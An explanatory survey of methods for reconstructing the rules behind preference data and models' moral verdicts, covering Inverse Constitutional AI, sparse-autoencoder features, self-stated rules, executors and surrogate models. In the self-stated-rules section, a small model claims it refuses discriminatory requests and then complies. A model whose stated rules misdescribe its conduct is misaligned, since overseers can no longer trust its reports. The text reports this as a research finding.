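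Testing mattered more than any other step. When Findeis and colleagues left out testing and filtering, results got worse on every dataset and were no better than guessing on the two with reversed choices. Removing near-duplicate principles had mixed effects, perhaps because repeating a principle helps when the model applying it tends to choose the other way.

The algorithm can also find rules that annotators probably did not intend to follow. From 1,000 pairs it produced 400 candidate rules, including one that favoured overly long responses. Where that rule applied, it matched 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes on chatbots. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles predict choices without showing why people made them, and that several constitutions may predict the same choices equally well.

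Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, traced many of the algorithm's weak candidates to its first step, where the proposer sees only one pair and tends to describe that pair. One principle it proposed was to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their first improved version asks for more general principles and keeps the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. Their second version first groups pairs whose two responses differ in similar ways in content, style and sentiment, then shows the proposer three pairs from the same group together.

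| Test data | Original | First version | Second version | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principles (50 pairs) | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings (500) | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary harmlessness data (500) | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The figures are the share of held-out choices that a language model reproduced using the extracted principles. In the top row, a two-point improvement amounts to one pair. The gain in the middle row is more convincing and suggests that showing several similar contrasts at once helps. On ordinary data, neither change made a difference. The last column is a control in which the model followed irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. It still reproduced 56.6% of the choices on the ordinary data, so the extracted principles added only about four points.

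### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A proposer suggests what a language model finds plausible, which may exclude the feature that matters. Movva, Peng and colleagues instead let a program search for numerical features that predict the outcome, and bring in a language model only to name them. Their method starts from an embedding $e$ of each text and trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that must rebuild the embedding from a few active features:

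$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The network learns the $W$ and $b$ terms by minimizing the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat e$, without using the outcome. TopK sets all but the $k$ largest features to zero, and ReLU sets any negative features to zero. Under this restriction, each feature in $z$ tends to respond to a single recognizable concept.

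Next, a regression predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most feature weights to exactly zero. For each feature with a nonzero weight, GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly and names the concept that separates them. It does this several times, and the program keeps the name that best lets another model tell the two groups apart.

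Movva and colleagues measure a feature's predictive power by its separation score, the difference in average outcome between texts that have the feature and texts that don't. If "permissible" counts as 1 and all eight types of lie are equally common, H and B both have a separation score of 0.5 and C has a score of 0. The method could therefore find B even if nobody had thought of it, as long as the cases vary in B and the embeddings capture it.

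A name may fit its feature badly, and the researchers prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let $Z$ record whether the feature is active in a text, and $\hat Z$ whether the named concept is present. Then for outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\ \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose a feature for B is active in half the lies, and the name "benefits the speaker's side" has 90% precision and 90% recall. Then $\delta = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, and the named concept must have a separation of at least 0.3.

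In tests on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant on held-out texts, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three rival methods. On the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the two rivals that relied most on language models took 10 to 15 hours and cost $11 and $70. One of those rivals predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating. A method that proposes rules from moral verdicts could make the same mistake with "permissible unless it wrongs someone", which nearly restates the verdict.

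The method outputs a list of concepts, and someone still has to combine H and B into a rule. The method may also miss a feature that counts in favour of a lie in one setting and against it in another, because the two effects can cancel in the average. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adjusts the selection step to account for context variables that the researcher names in advance.

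For choices between two options, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trains the autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The paper distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the paired responses never differ in some respect, no number of choices will reveal a preference about it. An investigator could use the method to find what a set of cases can measure before collecting any verdicts. This would show that the three opening tests in the previous section could not measure the effect of B, because none of them involved a lie that benefits the speaker's side.

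On seven datasets, the method's features achieved on average 67% of the improvement over chance of a fine-tuned reward model, which predicts which response people will prefer. The method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. The older algorithm missed, for example, that users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

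These features come from the text, so they can reflect surface details. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to compare language models' responses, and its hypotheses include corrupted characters and punctuation as well as requests for more context from the user. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the features are especially good for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. For detecting a concept already named, simpler methods did better in two large comparisons, though some newer results favour the features there too. Once a feature has suggested a concept such as "benefits the speaker's side", the investigator can label every case for that concept directly and ignore the feature.

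### Asking the model for its own rule

Asking the examined model for candidate rules takes much less work, but the rule a model states may not be the one it follows. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (*Self-CTRL*, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination. When a user then asked it to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers, it complied.

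To find out whether such statements are any use, Pres and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, once with Llama's stated rule and once without it. They scored the rules by

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the rule} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}},$$

which is 1 if the rule makes every prediction correct and 0 if it makes no difference. The untrained model's rules scored −0.09, slightly worse than nothing.

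They then trained the model for consistency between its stated rules and its answers. The model states a rule for a category of request and separately answers one request in that category, without seeing the rule. A jury of language models, each given a different ethical framework such as utilitarianism, scores how well the answer complies with the rule. Using different frameworks discourages vague rules, because the jurors are likely to disagree about what a vague rule requires.

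The researchers can use these scores to change the stated rules or the answers. Changing the rules raised the gain to 0.81. If Gemini were right 70% of the time without a rule, that gain would raise its accuracy to 94%. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its stated rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. Changing the answers instead cut the success rate of attacks on the model in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain was −0.29. Changing the answers also wouldn't help an investigator who wants to describe the original verdicts, because it replaces them.

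In early attempts, the stated rules were often just "be safe", which fits nearly any answer and so predicts none. Pres and colleagues therefore asked the model to specify what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also found that the training data must include cases on both sides of the rule, because if the model complies with every request in the data, a vague rule scores as well as a precise one. They expect the method to miss rare behaviours.

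The experiment concerned refusals, and repeating the training requires access to the model's weights. But an investigator can ask a model without this training for its rule in a single prompt, then add the answer to the hypothesis set and treat it like any other candidate.

### How much of the space gets proposed

Any of these sources can leave out the true rule, and there is usually no complete list of possible rules to check against. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the observations. In the first kind, the model sees what happens when someone disturbs each part of a system, and proposes diagrams of which parts affect which others. In the second, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional arrangements. In the third, it relates two parents' traits to their offspring's by proposing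 Boolean formulas, which are built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not".

For each puzzle, the model usually makes as many proposals as there are fitting hypotheses. Validity is the share of its proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of all fitting hypotheses that appear among them at least once. A model that proposes the same fitting hypothesis every time has perfect validity but recovers only that one hypothesis.

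If proposals are independent and the proposer offers hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$, it fails to offer $h$ in all $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p(h))^N$. Expected recovery over $M$ fitting hypotheses is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recovery}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\Big(1-(1-p(h))^N\Big).$$

Now suppose a few hypotheses, $K$ of them, have a combined probability $\alpha$ of being proposed on each attempt. The proposer can find at most all $K$ of these, and each attempt adds at most $1-\alpha$ other hypotheses on average, so the expected number of distinct hypotheses after $N$ attempts is at most $K + N(1-\alpha)$.

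After the three opening tests on lies, 32 of the 256 possible rules in H, C and B still fit the verdicts. The table compares two hypothetical proposers. The first splits 98% of its attempts equally among four familiar rules, including R2, and the other 2% equally among the remaining 28. The second proposes all 32 equally often.

| Proposals | Distinct rules expected, four favourites | Upper bound $4 + 0.02N$ | Distinct rules expected, no favourites |
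|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 20.4 |
| 96 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 30.5 |
| 320 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 32.0 |

Tripling the number of proposals from 32 to 96 adds about one rule. If "permitted if H and not B" is among the 28 neglected rules, it has a 7% chance of appearing in 96 proposals and would need about 970 for an even chance. More proposals will not help if the proposer cannot generate the rule.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives recovery on the hardest standard puzzles and on two larger ones that they gave to the three strongest models.

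| Model | Causal diagrams | Blocks | Boolean formulas | Causal diagrams (160 fit) | Blocks (125 fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 99% | 48% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 47% | 72% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 37% | 58% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 85% | 36% | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 49% | 24% | | |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 14% | 14% | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 6% | 11% | | |

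On the two larger puzzles every proposal was valid, so the shortfall came entirely from repetition. Some models came close to 100% because they could see their earlier proposals. With as many independent proposals as hypotheses, even a model equally likely to propose each hypothesis would recover fewer than two thirds of them. The formula is therefore a rough guide to these experiments, but it fits cases where an investigator sends the same prompt many times without showing the model its earlier answers.

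The percentages don't transfer to moral rules. Newer models would probably score higher, and the Boolean task is stricter than an investigator of verdicts needs. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 patterns of output, but the benchmark counts many formulas as different hypotheses even though they produce the same pattern. Moral rules are harder in other ways. A program can check whether a formula fits, but someone has to interpret a sentence about "serious harm" before it yields a verdict. The vocabulary is also open, so a proposer may never think of B, or may think of it but not combine it with H.

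The models' tendency to give simple answers seems more likely to carry over to moral rules. In one comparison on the Boolean task, none of the seven models recovered a fitting formula with more than three operators. A model with the same tendency would keep proposing the moral rule "permitted if H" and seldom add the exception.

### Getting more varied candidates

Chen and colleagues found that asking models for more proposals, or making their choice of words more random, did little to improve recovery. When they tripled the number of attempts on the hardest Boolean puzzles, recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

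The researchers had more success with stratified prompts, which ask for hypotheses of one exact level of complexity at a time. Overall recovery rose for four of the seven models, by up to 9 points, and Grok 4 went from finding none of the complex formulas to finding 17%. The other three did worse overall, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 26% to 6%. The researchers also divided the attempts among levels according to how many fitting formulas each level contained, a number nobody would know for moral rules.

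An investigator could easily adapt stratified prompts to the lies by asking separately for rules with one condition, rules with two, and rules with a condition and an exception. H, C and B yield six rules of the form "permitted if X, unless Y". Only one fits the three opening verdicts, and it is the rule the model follows. A proposer that would otherwise have offered R2 again would have to consider other rules, though it could find the right one only if its vocabulary included B.

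Chen and colleagues also suggest combining several models and using prompts that encourage diversity. The formula shows why adding a second proposer can help more than giving the first more attempts. Suppose the second proposes the true rule in 5% of its attempts and the first in only 0.07%. If they split 96 attempts equally, the chance that the true rule appears at least once is about 92%, compared with 7% if the first makes all 96. The second proposer has to tend to propose different rules from the first, and another language model trained on much the same text may not. A search for predictive features is a better complement, because it selects features by how well they predict the verdicts rather than by how likely a language model is to propose them.

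## How a list of rules is turned back into verdicts

Suppose a proposer has suggested two principles for the lies: "permit a lie that prevents serious harm" and "forbid a lie that benefits the speaker's own side". Together they mention everything the model's rule depends on. But they don't predict the model's verdict on the campaign worker who lies to a mob to protect fellow campaigners, because one permits that lie and the other forbids it. They also give no verdict on a lie that neither prevents serious harm nor benefits the speaker's side. The list becomes a candidate rule only when someone decides how to reach a verdict in such cases.

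*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) adds details that a bare principle leaves out. Before checking a developer's specification for contradictions, it gives each principle a precondition (when it applies), a postcondition (what the model must then do) and an authority level. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) puts priorities between values into separate clauses. Its longest constitution has ten principles about single values and sixteen clauses that rank or qualify them. The researchers can reverse one priority without changing any of the ten principles.

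Even a single principle needs interpretation if its words are vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 played the controller of an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. The laws were the same both times, but GPT-4 weighed the harms differently.

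Whatever makes these decisions and produces a verdict is the executor. It can be a language model, a vote or a decision tree.

### Two principles, four executors

An executor for the two principles about lies must specify which principle takes priority when both apply and what verdict to give when neither does. Each choice has two options, so there are four possible executors. The table shows their verdicts on the eight types of lie.

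| Types | Principles that apply | Model | Forbidding wins, default I | Permitting wins, default I | Forbidding wins, default P | Permitting wins, default P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | neither | I | I | I | P ✗ | P ✗ |
| 2, 4 | forbidding | I | I | I | I | I |
| 5, 7 | permitting | P | P | P | P | P |
| 6, 8 | both | I | I | P ✗ | I | P ✗ |
| Fidelity | | | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

A bad fit can therefore come from the way an executor combines principles, even when every relevant principle is on the list. The second executor, which gives precedence to the permission and otherwise forbids, gives the same verdicts as R2 ("permitted if H"). An investigator who saw its 75% fit might search for a missing feature, although B is already on the list.

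The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the investigator deletes the principle about the speaker's side and asks a language model to apply the other one. This executor already tends to judge self-serving lies impermissible. It answers "impermissible" for the campaign worker, perhaps reasoning that the remaining principle was never meant to excuse people who favor their own side, and does the same for every lie of types 6 and 8. Fidelity is 100% because the executor's own moral judgments have supplied the half of the model's rule that the list lacks.

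### Discoverer, annotator and executor

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles from a set of choices. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair of options and votes for A, for B or for "not applicable". An executor then turns the whole list of principles into a single choice. The paper measures how much the executor matters.

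They describe a principle by two numbers. Its coverage is the share of comparisons on which the annotator finds it applicable, and its accuracy is the share of those on which its vote matches the original choice. For an executor $E$ that predicts $\hat y_i^{(E)}$ on comparison $i$, where the original choice was $y_i$, the reconstruction accuracy over $n$ comparisons is

$$\mathrm{RA}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(E)} = y_i\big],$$

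and the agreement between two executors is

$$\mathrm{Agr}(E,E') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(E)} = \hat y_i^{(E')}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the original choices are a model's verdicts on held-out cases, reconstruction accuracy is the same as fidelity.

In this study, however, the choices were people's preferences between chatbot answers, not a model's moral verdicts. They came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset of conversations that often touch on social and ethical questions. Different people made the choices, which may not follow a single rule, so the accuracy figures can't be applied to moral verdicts. The problem of combining principles is the same in both settings.

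The researchers ran six language models on each dataset: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. This made 18 configurations. In each, they proposed principles with the original Inverse Constitutional AI method and selected 30 that worked well together under a majority vote on the training data. They then compared five executors:

- a language-model judge, which read the principles and both answers and picked one answer;
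- a majority vote of the applicable principles, with ties going to answer A;
- a priority vote, which followed the most accurate principle that applied;
- a single decision tree trained on the annotator's votes;
- LightGBM, a program that combines many small trees, trained on the same votes.

The table gives averages on held-out comparisons. "Refined" means ICAI+, an improved method for finding principles. The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 for agreement.

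| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the accuracies of the judge and the majority vote differ by only 3.8 points, but the two executors gave different answers on about 27% of comparisons. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree. The figures imply that the judge alone was right on 15.2% of comparisons and the majority vote alone on 11.4%, so most of the gains and losses from changing the executor cancelled out.

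Clifford and colleagues think the judge did better partly because it could ignore poor principles, use criteria missing from the list and settle conflicts by its own preferences. The largest gap was for GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM, where the judge matched 69.3% of choices, the majority vote 59.0% and the single tree 51.2%. But some of the majority vote's disadvantage came from having few votes to count. Each original principle covered only 17% of comparisons on average, so a typical comparison had about five votes out of a possible 30, and some must have had none or a tie. The researchers had balanced the order of the answers, so always choosing A in a tie is no better than tossing a coin. They had also picked the principles to suit a majority vote on the training data, where it scored 69.5%, but its score fell by nearly nine points on new comparisons.

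The trees had a different handicap. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves, or end points, to reproduce a majority vote of $d$ principles when $d$ is odd. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 leaves, whereas a tree that reproduces a priority order needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles, even if the choices depend on adding up many weak considerations.

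### What refinement improved

ICAI+ changes how the discoverer finds principles but doesn't change the executors. It tests each proposed principle on a sample of up to 100 comparisons and drops it early if it applies to fewer than 2% to 4% of them, depending on the configuration, or if its accuracy is below about 55%. If the accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ shows the discoverer examples where the principle succeeded and failed, and the discoverer rewrites it.

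The rewriting often adds an exception. The original method produced principles such as preferring the answer that uses bullet points. One ICAI+ principle is to prefer concrete specifics unless the user has asked for brevity. In the example of the lies, the equivalent would be "permit a lie that prevents serious harm, unless it benefits the speaker's own side". The written exception settles a conflict that the executor would otherwise have to resolve.

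Average coverage on held-out comparisons rose from 17% to 50%, and the average accuracy of single principles rose from 60% to 62%. The judge's reconstruction accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Better individual principles evidently don't guarantee a much better list, since principles can repeat one another or fail on the same comparisons. The majority vote's accuracy rose by about four points and nearly matched the judge's, so an investigator could use the vote, which is more transparent, and lose almost no accuracy. The two still disagreed on more than a fifth of comparisons.

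Higher agreement between executors is not by itself evidence of a better rule. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer wording in a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) made language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people. In the ICAI+ experiment, the majority vote also became more accurate, which is better evidence that the principles had improved.

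Different lists can score about equally well, so a good score does not identify one list as the right one. On PRISM, a judge matched 65.7% of held-out choices using principles from DeepSeek and 66.0% using principles from GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow.

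*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with rubrics from six methods. Five earlier methods produced between about 3 and 26 criteria on average, yet judges using each method's rubrics matched between 67% and 69% of human choices. For one rubric of 20 criteria, the average criterion applied to 3% of prompts in the dataset where the researchers measured this. That is an average of 0.6 applicable criteria per prompt, so at least 40% of prompts had none. The judge still had to choose an answer for those prompts, so it must have relied on something else.

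### The same words, read differently

A majority vote makes only the combining of votes transparent, because a language model still decides what each principle means. Clifford and colleagues had all six models annotate the same comparisons with the same principles. When two models both found a principle applicable, they voted the same way 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. A single model agreed with its own earlier votes on the original principles 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement is therefore ordinary inconsistency, but the models also seem to understand some principles differently.

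A list can therefore look worse than it is when a different model applies it. Findeis and colleagues gave their best constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval choices to three models. GPT-4o, which had written it, matched 70% of the choices, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku each matched about 59%.

A model may also read a rule differently depending on what else is on the list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification for its models. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

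For each model, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates when judged separately and when judged within the full list, and almost all of those rates were lower within the full list. The models were nearly perfect at combining the judgments they made while looking at the whole list, so the problem was how they read the individual rules. The overall answer contradicted the separate ones in 10–30% of conversations with two rules, rising to 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise is expected, because one mistaken "violated" among the separate answers is enough to cause a contradiction. If each of the 57 answers had a 1% chance of being such a mistake, 44% of conversations would contain at least one.

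A principle may therefore affect verdicts differently in a list than when tested alone. Requiring the models to judge every rule before giving an overall answer reduced inconsistency in three of the six models but increased it in two, so it was not a reliable remedy.

### Running the executor without the rules

An investigator can run the executor on the same cases with no rules to find out how much of a good fit comes from the executor itself. Clifford and colleagues did not do this, so we can't tell from their results how much of the judge's 64.5% came from the principles. Findeis and colleagues did run this comparison, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the table, "gain" is the share of the possible improvement that the rules achieved, as in the experiment on refusals.

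| Human choices | No rules | Extracted rules | Gain | Another group's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% | −0.15 | |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% | 0.54 | |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3% | 77.2% | 0.45 | 50.0% |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1% | 61.5% | 0.10 | 37.9% |

The first two rows have similar accuracies with rules, but their accuracies differ in the control, where GPT-4o had no list. On the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences and did slightly better without the list. The rules might still describe those preferences correctly, but the 68.5% accuracy is no evidence that they do. On the reversed choices, the rules made a large difference.

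The PRISM groups came from different regions and liked different chatbots. Each group's own rules reproduced its choices best, and the other group's rules did worse than no rules. Testing with another group's rules is a stronger control than an empty prompt, because it shows that the content of the rules matters, not just the presence of a list. Irrelevant rules serve the same purpose, as the preference for cats over dogs did on the harmlessness data. The two PRISM rows used the same choices to extract and test the rules, so they probably overstate how well the rules work.

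Even a large gain may not come entirely from the rules as written. Inverting GPT-4o's default choices would have matched 72.3% of the reversed AlpacaEval data, more than the extracted rules did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may lead a model to adopt an opposite persona and reverse its choices even where no principle applies.

Investigators can also reverse a rule and check whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with criteria for grading medical conversations. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one chatbot and 32.2% for answers by another. It is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may do much better. But an executor that fails this test is not applying the rules it was given, even if its fidelity is high.

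Written rules can still affect a judge. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better, for example because it was longer. Ordinary judges scored 40% to 47%, below chance, while those that wrote their own criteria first reached about 58%. Criteria written by people raised accuracy by another 27 points. But people wrote these criteria separately for each question, so the judge had less to decide than it would with a general moral principle. Similarly, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that a judge's reasoning effort made little difference until the researchers took away the answer key.

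The control is especially important for a model's moral verdicts. If the examined model is also the executor, it will reproduce its own verdicts about as often as it agrees with itself, with or without rules. Another language model may share many of its moral views, which leaves little room for the rules to improve agreement. Findeis and colleagues point out that reconstruction is most informative where the preferences differ from what the executor would have chosen without the rules.

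An investigator could first run the executor without rules and examine the cases where it disagrees with the examined model. Those cases aren't a sufficient test on their own, because with only two possible verdicts, every change counts as a correction. Even a list that made the executor answer at random would appear to fix about half of them. The investigator also needs to run irrelevant rules on the same cases for comparison, and to check that the real rules don't change verdicts that already matched the examined model's.

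## Fitting a simple readable model to the verdicts

A language model that applies written rules may add moral judgments of its own. An investigator can avoid this by having a program fit a surrogate model, a simple readable model that predicts the examined model's verdicts from the features of each case. The investigator first labels the features, such as H, C and B for the lies, and collects the verdicts. After the program fits the surrogate, the investigator measures its fidelity on held-out cases and reads the rule off its weights or branches. People or a language model still have to label the features, but the surrogate computes a verdict from them using only arithmetic.

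A complete list of cases and verdicts would match perfectly and explain nothing, so the program gives up some fidelity for simplicity. It looks for

$$\hat g = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = M(x_i)\big] - \lambda\,K(g)\right],$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the examined model's verdict on case $i$, $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of surrogates the program may choose from, and $K(g)$ is a surrogate's complexity, such as the number of features it uses. The constant $\lambda$ is the fidelity that each extra feature must bring to be worth including. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives an objective of this kind for scoring systems, which add up points: minimize the errors plus a penalty for every non-zero weight.

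Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and all eight types of lie are equally common. "Permitted if H and not B" then scores $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$, R1 ("never permitted") scores 0.75 and R2 ("permitted if H") scores 0.70, so the program picks the true rule. Now suppose that lies preventing serious harm are common, but only 2% of all cases both prevent serious harm and benefit the speaker's side. Adding "and not B" to R2 would raise fidelity by two points but increase the penalty by five, so the program picks R2, which has a fidelity of 98%.

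### What each kind of surrogate can express

| Form | "Permitted if H and not B" in this form | What it expresses badly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | +1 for H, −1 for B, permit above 0.5 | A feature whose effect reverses when another is present |
| Decision tree | Ask about H, and if yes, ask about B | A sum of many weak considerations |
| Rule list (ordered) | If B, forbid; otherwise if H, permit; otherwise forbid | A sum of many weak considerations |
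| Rule set (unordered) | Permit if any listed condition holds; the only one is "H and not B" | A sum of many weak considerations |

No linear score can express "permitted if exactly one of C and B is present". Each feature's weight would have to exceed the threshold, while their sum would have to stay at or below it. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, but then a lie with neither feature would also be permitted. A tree can express this rule with three questions. With enough questions, a tree can express any rule in yes-or-no features, but it may then be too large to read. An additive model falls between the two in expressive power. It replaces each weight with a curve, so a consideration can count only above a certain level, but one feature still can't change the effect of another.

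For choices between two options, a surrogate can use the differences between their attributes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes each option by four attributes at low, medium or high levels, coded −1, 0 and 1, and asks a language model to choose three times for each prompt. A logistic regression then models the log odds of choosing option A using a weighted sum of the attribute differences between A and B. The researchers treat the result as a working reconstruction of the decisions, not as direct access to how the language model makes them.

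Any surrogate that scores each option and favours the higher score implies a ranking. If a model prefers honesty to loyalty, loyalty to fairness and fairness to honesty, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices fit a ranking, using 12 sets of vignettes that varied in severity and in the order of the options. No model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles on all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 came closest, with 10. An investigator can run this test before fitting a surrogate, and a failure rules out every surrogate that assumes a single fixed ranking.

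Even a suitable form may need many terms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra describe 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. It could query the models but not see inside them. On average, its surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs, but they had a median of 128 terms. A surrogate fitted by an analyst had 42 terms and reproduced 95.9%. Liu and Yang acknowledge that nobody could read the longer descriptions at a glance.

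### CLoVE and GloVE

These surrogates need a list of features, which an investigator with thousands of free-text cases may not have. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts from the texts and builds rules out of them. Its CLoVE algorithm explains single decisions, and GloVE merges those explanations into general rules. The paper studies two safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which are language models that label requests harmful or harmless.

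In one example from the paper, the filter wrongly labels a request for instructions on cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE first has a separate language model argue for each label and condense its arguments into short concepts. It then uses LIME, a program that finds the words that influenced the filter by making altered copies of the text and fitting a small linear model to the filter's answers. Here LIME picks out "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another language model drops any concept that the influential words don't support. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

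For the campaign worker's lie, an explanation of this kind would be "impermissible BECAUSE it benefits the speaker's side DESPITE preventing serious harm". The DESPITE clause records which consideration was outweighed, which a bare list of principles omits. CLoVE's check on concepts shows only that a language model links the concept to some influential words. Gajcin and colleagues write that the check verifies concepts as causally sufficient to flip the decision, but CLoVE never removes a concept and reruns the filter.

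GloVE puts all the concepts into a graph, in one group for "harmful" and another for "harmless", and links concepts that appeared on opposite sides of the same explanation. It then repeats three steps:

1. A program selects a cluster of similar concepts from one group.
2. A language model suggests several labels for the cluster. A tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept entails each label, and GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts entail with a probability above a threshold.
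3. The label replaces those concepts and takes over their links.

Each concept left at the end becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF violence DESPITE fictional setting". The rule applies to a text that contains the main concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts. A concept without links becomes a rule by itself.

Merging concepts preserves every link but also extends the rules to new combinations. If one explanation links stabbing to a video game and another links poisoning to a murder mystery, merging stabbing and poisoning into "violence" links violence to both settings. The final rule then covers poisoning in a video game, a combination found in neither explanation.

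Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that fits a decision tree to influential words. The table shows how often each method's rules matched the filter's labels on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
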